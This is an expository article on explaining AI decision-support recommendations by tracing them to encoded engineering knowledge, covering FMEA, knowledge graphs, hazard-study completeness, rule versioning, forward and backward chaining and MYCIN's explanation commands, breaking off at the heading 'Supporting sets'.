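# Explaining AI recommendations by tracing them to encoded engineering knowledge

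## Background: recommendations derived from engineering knowledge

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action to a person who remains responsible for the decision. Engineers use such software in power stations, chemical plants, vehicles and aircraft, where much of the equipment is safety-critical, meaning its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. The advice may be to distrust a sensor, run an extra test on a design, or send a mechanic. Some of these systems learn from data, while others apply rules, equations and models that engineers have written down, and can show the steps from the recorded facts to the advice.

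The steps matter because somebody has to act on the result. An operator who sees an odd reading needs both a verdict and "a reason they can check" (*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, 2026). MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could already list the rules behind its advice. It is less settled how useful such a list is to the person reading it.

### Three engineering cases

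In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) tested a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID on the purification loop of a test facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The facility circulates liquid sodium, which cools some types of reactor. PRO-AID holds simplified equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in each component, and each equation relates several sensor readings. If the two sides of an equation differ by more than measurement noise can explain, the tool registers a non-zero residual. Each fault on the tool's list affects its own set of residuals.

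For the trial, the facility's operators added a false 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals became active, a combination that matched only a fault in that thermocouple. The language model GPT-4 then wrote out the diagnosis and named the sensors behind each residual. When asked why the other faults did not fit, it answered that each would have activated a different combination.

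Failure analysis comes earlier, at the design stage. It usually takes the form of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of how each part can fail, why, and with what effect. The US armed forces formalised the method in 1949, and car makers now use an industry handbook for it. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reproduces a row from that handbook for the motor that raises a car window. The cause of the failure is that the body holding the motor's carbon brushes bends where it touches a brush. The failure mode is that the motor intermittently connects the wrong coils. The effect, which has a severity of 6, is that the motor turns too slowly and with too little torque. Rows like this link into chains, because the failure of a small part causes a failure in the assembly that contains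 it. A person has to follow these chains by eye in a spreadsheet, but a program can follow them once engineers encode the rows formally.

The third case is a maintenance decision. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser that IBM researchers deployed within maintenance-management software and evaluated on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites. For each asset, it gathers past work orders, summarises the meter readings, and takes from FMEA records the failure mechanisms that are plausible for that kind of equipment. A language model writes the assessment within those limits and classifies the asset as "normal", "needs attention" or "not enough data". Fixed rules classify the asset separately, and a disagreement between the two results points to a possible error in the model's reasoning.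 Practitioners estimate that the manual work takes 20 to 30 minutes per asset, while the software takes 15 to 30 seconds. They still sometimes overrule the software, mostly because they know of a local circumstance or planned change that is missing from the records.

### Knowledge base, reasoner and derivation

The facts, rules and models that such a system draws on make up its knowledge base, which commonly contains an ontology or a knowledge graph. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of a field's concepts and relations, with logical statements about them, such as that every failure mode belongs to some component. A knowledge graph stores individual facts as entities joined by labelled relations, such as *brush holder – part of – window motor*. The vocabulary can be quite small. The ontology in *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025), which covers the making of car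 parts and electronic components, has 97 classes, including 44 kinds of action and 23 kinds of component. Storing the facts takes more entries. In *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025), the model of one production line needed 165 entities, and the line's maintenance records added 1,176 more.

A reasoner is the program that draws conclusions from all this, and a derivation is the series of steps by which a conclusion follows from facts and rules. A short one comes from car electronics. An industry handbook recommends a physical stress analysis for components with more than 64 pins. Novacek, Viehl and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning-supported Robustness Validation of Automotive E/E Components*, encoded that sentence as two statements:

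1. A component with more than 64 pins has a high pin count.
2. A component with a high pin count requires a physical stress analysis.

Given a controller with 100 pins, the reasoner applies the first statement, then the second, and recommends the analysis. Keeping the two statements separate lets engineers change which components an analysis covers without changing the definitions. A developer who doubts the recommendation can check the pin count and the handbook.

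Derivations can carry numbers too. Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025), in *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, built a knowledge graph of a simplified auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies emergency cooling water to the steam generators of a nuclear plant. Three storage tanks sit under an AND gate: the function above them succeeds only if all three tanks do. The program therefore multiplies their probabilities of success, a step that assumes the tanks fail independently. Suppose two tanks are sound, at 0.99 each, and the third has probably failed, at 0.10. The function's probability of success is then

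0.99 × 0.99 × 0.10 ≈ 0.098.

If that figure is below a set threshold, the program marks the function as impacted. It continues the calculation upward in the same way until it reaches the goals of the whole system.

### Models explained by their influential inputs

A learned model contains no such statements. Training adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit the examples, and a separate method then estimates how much each input contributed to a given output. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the inputs as positive and negative scores. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommended change in medication, with scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. A clinician can see which measurements moved the output, but not the medical reason why they should. Meske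 and colleagues distinguish the question "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?", and these scores answer only the first.

In *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026) trained models to flag abnormal vibration in a rotary valve at a dairy plant, then ranked the vibration inputs by influence. They expected the ranking to help maintenance staff trust the result. However, the data partly reflect how the sensor was installed. The team attributes the stronger vibration along two of the three axes to how the sensor sat on the rotor.

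Nobody had measured wear on the valve, so the researchers labelled a record anomalous if its overall vibration was 0.5 mm/s or less. They reasoned that a running rotor vibrates continuously and that a quieter record departs from this pattern. The threshold was close to the median, and 45% of the records were labelled anomalous. The best model then reproduced the labels on all 258 test records. This is good evidence that the model learned the rule, but it is not evidence about the valve's condition. A derivation would have been more useful here than a ranking, because it would have fit on one line: vibration 0.48, limit 0.5, therefore anomalous. A mechanic reading that line could immediately question why low vibration should indicate a fault.

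*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) also objects that SHAP and similar post-hoc methods build an approximation of the model, so an engineer who disputes a score is disputing the approximation rather than the model itself. This is true of many models, but not of the "explainable boosting machine" that Mhapsekar and colleagues prefer. It computes its output as a sum of separate functions of the inputs, and the contributions it reports are the actual terms of that sum. A learned model's arithmetic can therefore be explained exactly, but the explanation still contains no engineering reason that anyone could look up in a handbook or test against physics.

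Many current systems combine the two approaches. In a sample answer from *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026), the software recommends immediately opening a work order for a machine, citing a failure probability of about 1.00 against a threshold of 0.50, a high severity, and a list of valves and filters to inspect. Anyone can follow the comparison with the threshold, but the probability comes from a learned model.

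### The claim about confidence

Advocates of encoded knowledge often make claims about how people respond to it as well as about its logic. Younus and colleagues write that being able to explain how an outcome came from structured domain knowledge "significantly enhances confidence in AI-generated recommendations". In that passage they cite a 2021 paper by Hodkiewicz and colleagues for an ontology that infers the system-level consequences of component failures. The citation supports the view that a reasoner can carry out the inference, but Younus and colleagues cite no measurement there of the effect on confidence. Elsewhere in the review they are more guarded, and write that establishing confidence in AI-assisted FMEA will take robust validation and benchmarks for the quality of the reasoning.

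O'Donncha and colleagues state that trust in industrial maintenance depends on traceability, but they evaluated only the text. They counted unsupported statements, which were rare, and checked how often the language model's category agreed with the fixed rules. With work orders as the main evidence, agreement rose from 68% to 89% once the prompt spelled out the criteria. These figures are useful for deciding whether to install the software, but they do not measure engineers' trust. Dave and colleagues also call the operator's ability to understand and trust a diagnosis paramount, but they report no trial in which operators read one.

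The gap exists across explainable AI. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 128 (0.7%) mentioned human testing in the title or abstract and had in fact tested their explanations on people. A keyword search will have missed some studies, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Some of the papers without a test argued that their system was explainable by design and so needed none. Builders of rule-based systems may find that argument especially tempting, since anyone can read their rules.

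### Different meanings of "traceability"

Part of the trouble is the word. Younus and colleagues use "traceability" for the logical path to a conclusion, and also for the links between an FMEA and the design and requirements it belongs to. At least five kinds of record go by the name or sit close to it:

- A derivation trace is the stored record of the facts and rules that a reasoner used to reach a particular conclusion.
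- Requirements traceability links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it, often as material for a safety case (a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).
- Data provenance records where a fact or rule came from, who approved it and in which version.
- A source citation points to a document that is supposed to support a statement.
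- An activity log lists who did what, and when.

A system can provide one of these and lack another. Gronewald, Emrich and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining*, describe an auditor who inspects a door before a building's demolition and finds that the software has wrongly classed it as a fire door. The system stores the correction with the time and the auditor's name and reasoning, but a later reader would need the derivation trace to find the inference that produced the mistake. The sample answer in *IndustryAssetEQA* includes a provenance record naming the sensor statistics involved, but no derivation of the probability that triggered the advice.

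### Three questions about a derivation trace

Applied to derivation traces, the claim about confidence contains three separate questions.

An explanation is faithful if its trace reports what the system did. At Argonne, PRO-AID reached its diagnosis by matching residuals, and GPT-4 wrote the text that an operator would read. When GPT-4 explained which faults had been ruled out, it listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9, and gave F6 as the diagnosis. The numbering suggests that there was also an F5, which the answer omits. The omission, if it is a slip, did not affect the diagnosis, but it shows that an explanation produced separately from the reasoning can differ from it.

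**Does the derivation support the conclusion?** A conclusion can be false even when every step follows, because a fact or rule in the knowledge base may be wrong. In the three-tank example, if somebody had entered an OR gate, under which one working tank is enough, the same probabilities would give 1 − (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.90), or 0.99991, and the alarm would disappear. GPT-4 made errors of this kind when Marandi and colleagues had it build their graph from a description of the plant, getting an average of 2.2 of the 33 gates wrong over five runs. A faithful trace would show the wrong gate just as it was entered, and only a reader who knows the plant would notice the error.

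To find out whether reading the trace makes people rely on the system more appropriately, researchers have to show them some wrong recommendations and see whether the trace helps to catch them. Reliance means acting on advice, not just saying that one trusts it, and it is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Higher confidence alone would be a poor sign, since it could rise for both. Gronewald and colleagues, drawing on an earlier experiment on detecting deception, warn that explanations can make users more confident without making them more accurate if users cannot scrutinise what they read. In the Argonne trial, the researchers knew the diagnosis was correct because the fault had been planted, but an operator on shift would not have that knowledge.

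## How engineering knowledge is encoded, and where errors enter

GPT-4 put wrong gates into the model of the feedwater system before any reasoner ran. Errors of this kind can enter in many ways, because somebody has to turn drawings, manuals and experience into statements that a program can apply. Much of the raw material is already in FMEA tables.

### From a table row to a rule

Take an invented cooling system in which pump P-101 sends water through heat exchanger E-4, while a second pump, P-102, stands by. Its FMEA might contain this row:

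| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump water through E-4 | Flow stops | Degraded bearing | E-4 loses cooling | Switch to the standby pump |

*Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* describes a way to encode such rows, which its researchers applied to 1,213 records from 11 FMEA datasets.

GPT-4o first broke each phrase into concepts, which it sorted into actions, states, components and parameters. It then matched each concept to an entry in the ontology or created a new entry. Given "Placing a chip", for example, it extracted the action "placement" and the component "chip". A string search returned "place" and "pallet" as possible entries for the action, and the model selected "place". In the pump row, "degraded bearing" would become the state *degraded* and the component *bearing*.

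The cells then need classes and relations. The researchers put failure modes, causes and effects into a single class, *failure*, which lets one row link to the next in a chain. They linked failures to each other with the relation *has cause*, and linked each failure to a function with *happens at*. A further relation, *precedes*, puts the functions in order. The pump row becomes:

- flow stops – *has cause* – degraded bearing
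- E-4 loses cooling – *has cause* – flow stops
- flow stops – *happens at* – pump water through E-4

Structure like this helps when people describe the same fault in different words. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* reports a search for a failure with few exact precedents in the records. In the top eight results, the structured records gave 100% precision (the share of returned items that are correct) and 62.5% recall (the share of correct items that are returned). The baseline gave 50% and 37.5%. However, some structured searches about assembly also wrongly returned failures from press-fitting.

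The three pump statements can answer queries, but nothing follows from them yet about a particular pump with a hot bearing. The manufacturing-line project went no further towards rules. Its researchers trained a model on the graph to rank probable causes, with a penalty for any cause at a process step later than the failure. To get a rule, an engineer has to replace the names with variables and state what a reasoner may conclude:

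cools(x, y) and may_stop(x) → may_lose_cooling(y)

In words, if pump x cools heat exchanger y, and x may stop, then y may lose cooling.

Writing the rule takes judgement that the table does not supply. The row records only that a degraded bearing can stop the flow, so the engineer adds "may". The engineer also has to reverse the direction, because *has cause* runs from effect to cause and the rule runs from cause to effect. If the engineer wrote the rule backwards, so that a stopped pump implied a degraded bearing, the diagnosis would be wrong whenever a blown fuse had stopped the pump. The row also contains no way to recognise a degraded bearing from instrument readings, so someone has to find that elsewhere.

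### The pump example in full

Suppose the engineers finish the job, and the knowledge base contains these facts:

- **F1:** The bearing temperature of P-101 is 96 °C.
- **F2:** The vibration of P-101 is 9.2 mm/s.
- **F3:** P-101 cools E-4.
- **F4:** P-102 is the standby pump for E-4.
- **A1:** P-102 has no recorded fault.

It also contains these rules:

- **R0:** A pump with no recorded fault is available.
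- **R1:** High temperature together with high vibration means bearing degradation. ("High" is above 90 °C and above 7 mm/s.)
- **R2:** A degraded bearing may stop the pump's flow.
- **R3:** A heat exchanger may lose cooling if its pump may stop.
- **R4:** If a heat exchanger may lose cooling and its standby pump is available, recommend switching to the standby.

A reasoner uses these entries to recommend switching from P-101 to P-102. P-102 may develop the same problem because both pumps take their bearing oil from one tank and that oil is contaminated, but nobody entered these facts.

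The entries come from different sources and can go wrong in different ways. F1 and F2 come from sensors, which can drift. F3 and F4 come from a piping drawing, which may be out of date. R2 and R3 come from the FMEA row, R4 from an operating procedure, and R1 perhaps from the pump maker's manual. A1 rests on the absence of a record, so it holds if P-102 is healthy but also if nobody has inspected P-102 for two years. R0 treats the two cases alike because it relies on the closed-world assumption, under which anything unrecorded counts as false.

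### What rules, ontologies, fault trees and equations can express

If-then rules are only one way to write down what engineers know about this cooling system. Each common form suits some of that knowledge and leaves out the rest.

| Form | The cooling system in this form | Suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | R0 to R4 | Conditions and the action to take | Matters of degree: 89 °C counts as normal, 91 °C as high |
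| Ontology | Every centrifugal pump is a pump; no pump is both failed and available | Kinds, parts and contradictions | Arithmetic and change over time |
| Fault tree | E-4 loses cooling if P-101 stops AND P-102 fails to start | Combinations of failures and their probabilities | Partial failures and gradual decline |
| Physics-based model | Heat removed = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise | Amounts and rates | Procedures and responsibilities |

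A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of basic events that could cause it. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives two examples of basic events: a pump that fails to start and a pump that fails to run for 24 hours. An engineer can assign a probability to each basic event and use these to calculate the probability of the unwanted event, as in the three-tank example.

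Equations add quantities that R3 lacks. Suppose 10 kg of water flows through E-4 each second and warms by 12 °C. Water takes up about 4.19 kJ per kilogram for each degree, so the exchanger removes 10 × 4.19 × 12 ≈ 503 kW. If the failing pump delivers only half the flow and the heat load stays the same, the water has to warm by 24 °C. That figure is more useful than "may lose cooling" to an operator deciding whether to switch pumps now or at the end of the shift. However, a heat balance does not contain the site's procedure for changing pumps.

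The choice of form also affects what people are likely to notice. The shared oil tank would fit easily into a fault tree as one basic event beneath both pumps, and a team drawing the two branches might well ask what they have in common. R0 to R4 cannot represent the tank until somebody writes a rule about shared supplies. If the team never thinks of the tank, it will be missing whichever form they use.

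### How much hazard studies find

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant and asks what would happen if a process variable departed from its intended value, for example if a pipe had no flow. Teams do miss hazards. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment, and write that neither HAZOP nor failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is guaranteed to find every hazard.

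It is awkward to measure what a team misses, because nobody has the full list of hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, got round this by using a competition for a UK Ministry of Defence contract. Two contractors analysed equipment for the same land-based platform, using HAZOP, checklists and past experience. They ended with 40 and 41 hazards, of which an independent auditor judged 35 to be common to both lists. The researchers then applied a formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations from two successive catches:

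estimated total = 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 46.9

By this estimate, the contractors had found about 85% and 87.5% of the hazards. Halfway through the project, their lists had contained 46 and 40 hazards with only 22 in common, which implied that each contractor had found roughly half. Some of the difference came from optional features that the customer later dropped.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams mainly find the easy ones, the overlap grows, the estimated total shrinks, and the percentages come out too high, so 85% is probably an overestimate. The contractors also missed ordinary hazards. Only one listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. They also disagreed about consequences. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but two hazards were rated "negligible" by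 one contractor and "catastrophic" by the other. Differences in design, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, explained some of these cases.

Accident records provide another way to check hazard analyses. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared HAZOP results with parallel analyses of the same plant and with actual accidents. Caseley and colleagues report that, in this study, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope but 71% of those in accident reports.

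A later study found a lower identification rate. *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a database. Evaluators judged on paper which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified if a team had applied them to the whole plant. They put the share at 55% overall, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for factors in management and information. The evaluators already knew what had gone wrong, which if anything should have raised these figures. Maintenance errors were among the hardest factors to identify, and contaminated oil could easily result from one.

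The clearest comparison of separate FMEA teams comes from two English hospitals, where each team analysed how the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin were used. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then checked the teams' work against 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which was also the failure staff reported most often. The sample is small and staff do not report every incident, but an omitted dose is a fairly obvious type of failure for the teams to overlook.

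In Lauridsen and colleagues' project, seven organisations analysed the same ammonia storage plant after the same site visit and with the same documents. All seven identified the most important hazardous events, although the scenarios they chose differed substantially in detail. Six then estimated frequencies. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, their estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years, partly because one team assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year, while others assumed constant use. The six agreed on which events were least likely. An encoded ranking of hazards may therefore be more reliable than the frequencies behind it.

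FMEA teams also score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a UK radiotherapy centre differed by more than five points on at least one score for 17 of 34 failure modes. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* found much better agreement between two groups with different amounts of training, with only 5% of the combined risk scores differing significantly. Wording may account for some of this variation. The physicists in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* had interpreted the same failure modes differently, and their scores became closer after they rewrote the entries as concrete scenarios. Revising entries this way before encoding a table would help engineers, because a reasoner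 has no way to clarify an ambiguous entry.

Teams introduce another flaw when they multiply the three scores into a risk priority number, because the scores only give an order. The distance between 3 and 4 need not equal that between 8 and 9. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, with severity first. Both come to 192, but raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first and 24 to the second. A rule that triggers action above some risk priority number would pass this inconsistency on to the recommendations.

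### Extraction by language models

Expert workshops are expensive, so several groups have given part of the work to language models. In *From Documents to Database*, Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Granite-3-8B-Instruct, to list the places where 12 types of equipment could fail. Experts had listed an average of 21 such places per type. Without any documents, the model reached a precision of 5% and a recall of 11%. With the five most relevant extracts from an equipment guide, it reached 66% and 72%. With the whole guide in the prompt, precision rose to 99% and recall to 84%.

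Even the best of these results omits about three failure locations per machine. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers wrote the guides themselves and made sure they contained the answers, which real manuals may not. In the finished FMEA, each location branches into degradation mechanisms, then their causes, then maintenance tasks, so a mistake near the top spoils everything below it. The tool therefore lets an expert correct each level before the model starts on the next.

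More recent models show a similar gap between precision and recall on a neighbouring task. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) tested them on scientific papers rather than engineering files. When the models had to compile sets of items from many papers, GPT-5.4 reached a precision of 94.8% and a recall of 86.9%, and Gemma 4 reached 95.4% and 81.1%. On another group of questions, working through the papers one at a time reversed the gap for several models. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 72.5% but a precision of only 60.5%.

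Omissions are more troublesome in a knowledge base than false entries, because a reviewer can see a false entry and delete it but has to think of a missing one unprompted. Models have improved since these tests, and their error rates are probably lower, but even a perfect extractor would recover only what the documents contain. If no manual or drawing mentions that P-101 and P-102 share an oil tank, someone who knows the site has to add it.

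### Ageing, versions and approval

An entry that was correct when written can become wrong when the plant changes. If P-101 is fitted with a different type of bearing, 96 °C may be a normal temperature, but R1 will still diagnose degradation. If a contractor reroutes the pipes, F4 may become false. Younus and colleagues describe conventional FMEA documents as static and poorly suited to continuing design changes, and note that companies often treat them as a compliance exercise.

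Version control deals with part of this. Engineers keep each superseded version of a rule alongside the current one, with dates, so that someone investigating a recommendation from last March can see the rule that applied in March. A full entry for R1 might look like this:

- **Version:** 3, in force since 4 May 2026. Version 2 had a temperature limit of 85 °C.
- **Provenance:** the pump maker's manual, entered by a reliability engineer.
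- **Rationale:** a worn rolling bearing has more friction, which heats it, and lets the shaft move, which increases vibration.
- **Scope:** pumps with rolling bearings.
- **Approval:** the site's senior engineer for rotating equipment.
- **Next review:** at any change of bearing or lubricant, and otherwise after two years.

Readers can use the provenance to find out whom to ask about the rule. The rationale, which is the reason the rule is right, helps them judge whether it still applies. For example, an engineer who has just installed a plain bearing, which has no rollers, can see from the rationale that R1 needs to be reviewed.

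The approver should compare the changed rule with its source. Because a change to one rule can alter conclusions elsewhere, the approver should also have the reasoner rerun past cases with known outcomes and review every recommendation that changes. In those cases, going back to the 85 °C limit might catch one more failing bearing but also produce a dozen recommendations for needless pump replacements. An engineer should decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and the entry should name that engineer.

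In *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl interviewed 13 experts who build or study knowledge graphs. They found that provenance tracking was widely seen as critical, but its methods had gaps and lacked standards. Checking a graph's quality still depended heavily on human effort. That effort can improve quality. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification* (2025) examined how fully HAZOP reports list a plant's existing protections, and found that completeness varied with the study leader's experience and improved when teams later revalidated the work.

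### Traffic law as a set of rules

Encoded traffic laws are even harder to maintain, because legislators wrote them for human readers, each country has its own, and courts keep reinterpreting them. The German car-parts supplier HELLA announced that it was developing software called the Traffic Rule Engine with the testing company TÜV Rheinland, and planned to update the rules in vehicles over the air (HELLA, 2024). HELLA later said the software covered regulations, traffic laws and case law for the country where a vehicle would drive, and used sensor and map data to assess planned manoeuvres (HELLA, 2025).

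In 2026 HELLA's software venture, Ignite, began working with Oxford Semantic Technologies, whose product RDFox stores and reasons over a knowledge graph. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* describes simulation-based software that compares a vehicle's actions with machine-readable traffic rules. The partners want the results to help manufacturers show regulators why a vehicle acted as it did.

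Suppose a law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance from the car in front. A program needs a number, so an engineer might choose the distance the car covers in two seconds, which is about 56 metres at 100 km/h. That choice is an interpretation of the law. If a court later decides that two seconds is too short on a wet road, the encoded rule is out of date, even though the text of the law has not changed.

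Rules can also conflict, for instance when a car can only leave a cyclist enough room by crossing a solid line. *Explainable Compliance in AD* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk, lists conflicting constraints as a difficulty, along with legal interpretation and differences between countries. In *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance*, Kortmann (2026) promises that the software handles ambiguity systematically and resolves conflicts deterministically, with proof trees and decision logs as evidence. Deterministic software gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, which makes it easier to test. But a person still decided which rule takes priority, and if that decision was wrong, the software will repeat the mistake in every car.

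Kortmann is Ignite's chief technology officer, and both partners have a commercial interest in the project. According to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *Jens Neuser* (2026), a director of business development leads the engine's global rollout. Oxford Semantic Technologies sells RDFox and belongs to Samsung Electronics. The trade press has been enthusiastic. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, suggests that the collaboration, if it succeeds, could be one of the most significant advances in certifying autonomous vehicles. Computer Weekly quotes executives from both companies and an Oxford professor who co-founded one of them, but gives no figures on how often the encoded rules agree with a lawyer's reading of the law. An outside group could measure this by giving the same traffic scenes to the software and to several traffic lawyers,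 then counting how often the software disagrees with the lawyers and how often the lawyers disagree with each other.

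## How a reasoner records a derivation

A reasoner can apply the rules engineers have encoded by working from the facts to conclusions, or from a question back to the facts. The direction affects its speed and whether it has a record of its steps to show an engineer afterwards.

### Forward and backward chaining

In forward chaining, the reasoner finds every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to its store, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. That end state is a fixpoint. With the entries F1 to F4, A1 and R0 to R4 from the pump example, the run takes five rounds:

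1. F1 and F2 satisfy R1, so P-101 has a degraded bearing. A1 satisfies R0, so P-102 is available.
2. By R2, P-101 may stop.
3. By R3 and F3, E-4 may lose cooling.
4. By R4 and F4, with P-102 available, the reasoner recommends switching to P-102.
5. No rule adds anything, and the run ends.

R0 needs special treatment because it depends on the absence of a record. Suppose another rule records a fault on any pump that failed its last start test. If the reasoner applied R0 before that rule, it could wrongly mark P-102 as available, and the error would remain because later rounds only add conclusions. *Does SRL Pave the Road to Explainable Reasoning?* (Maes, Tam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, stratification, as it appears in a rule language that the web standards body W3C is drafting. The reasoner sorts the rules into layers and finishes every rule that could record a fault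 before starting R0's layer. If a rule depends on the absence of something that depends on the rule itself, no such order exists, and the draft standard treats the rule set as ill-formed.

In backward chaining, the reasoner starts with a goal, such as deciding whether to recommend the switch. It looks for rules that could conclude this, finds R4, and makes R4's conditions its next goals. One of these, whether E-4 may lose cooling, leads to R3, then R2, then R1, which requires a temperature and a vibration reading. If the vibration reading is not on record, the program can ask the operator for it. The reasoner never tries rules about unrelated equipment.

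A backward chainer has to keep track of which goal each smaller goal serves, so it produces a derivation as a by-product. A forward chainer needs only the conclusions to continue, so it does not have to record how it reached them. Maes and colleagues built two engines for the draft language, and both derived the same number of statements on each of the 25 test workloads. One engine only chains forward and outputs a list of conclusions without provenance. The other chains backward for some rules and gets proof trees from the backward chaining. It was also two to six times as fast, mainly because it does not send each rule through a general query engine.

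Forward chainers can keep a record too. Zhao, Subotić and Scholz (2019), in *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog*, added one to Soufflé, an engine that analyses computer programs and can derive tens of millions of statements in a run. Alongside each statement, Soufflé stores the number of the rule that produced it and the height of its shortest known derivation. When a user asks about a statement, the engine uses these two numbers to rebuild the derivation, a few levels at a time. Keeping this record increased running time by 27% and memory use by 45% on average.

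### The pump derivation as a tree

A derivation has the shape of a tree. The conclusion is at the root, the leaves are recorded facts, and everything in between follows by one rule from the items directly below it. For the pump recommendation, with each rule in brackets beside the conclusion it produced, the tree is:

```
Recommend switching from P-101 to P-102        [R4]
├─ E-4 may lose cooling                        [R3]
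│  ├─ P-101 may stop                           [R2]
│  │  └─ P-101 has a degraded bearing          [R1]
│  │     ├─ F1: bearing temperature is 96 °C
│  │     └─ F2: vibration is 9.2 mm/s
│  └─ F3: P-101 cools E-4
├─ F4: P-102 is the standby pump for E-4
└─ P-102 is available                          [R0]
   └─ A1: P-102 has no recorded fault
```

The tree has a height of 4, counted in steps from the root to the lowest leaf. Forward chaining also reached the recommendation in round 4, so Soufflé would store "R4, height 4" beside the recommendation.

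One conclusion can have many trees, and circular rules can give it infinitely many. If one rule states that wear causes vibration and another that vibration causes wear, a tree can go round this loop any number of times before it ends in a sensor reading. Soufflé avoids such detours by returning a tree of minimal height, which also takes relatively little computation to find. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures*, studied how much computation it takes to search through all the possible steps of a proof. If the number of possible steps is manageable, a program can find the shallowest proof in polynomial time. Finding the proof with the fewest statements is NP-complete, which means that every known method can become impractically slow as the problem grows.

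### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

The practice of showing users this tree began as a debugging aid in MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an early command, RULE, displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the developers recognised that physicians could use the same information if it were in English. The rules were built from about 60 standard building blocks, so a program could translate them with templates. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

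MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both use what its developers called a history tree, which MYCIN built as it chained backward. Each node holds a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and the question MYCIN asked the physician or the rules it tried. For each rule, the node records whether it succeeded and, if not, why. Typing WHY moves the physician up the tree to the goal that the current question serves, and typing HOW moves down to the evidence for a statement.

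*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a dialogue in which MYCIN asks, as its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

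When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that it is trying to use the category in Rule 003 to find the organism's identity. It has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. The physician then moves down by typing HOW to see the basis for the conclusion about oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 027, with a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures the strength of the evidence. When the physician asks HOW about the staining test result, MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites question 11.

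That branch ends with the physician's own statement. If the physician misread the stain, the history tree would not reveal the error, although the reminder might prompt a second look. In the pump example, HOW would similarly stop at the temperature reading. MYCIN's rules also did not include the medical reasons behind them, so a physician could trace the evidence for a rule's conditions but not find out why the rule was right.

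### Supporting sets

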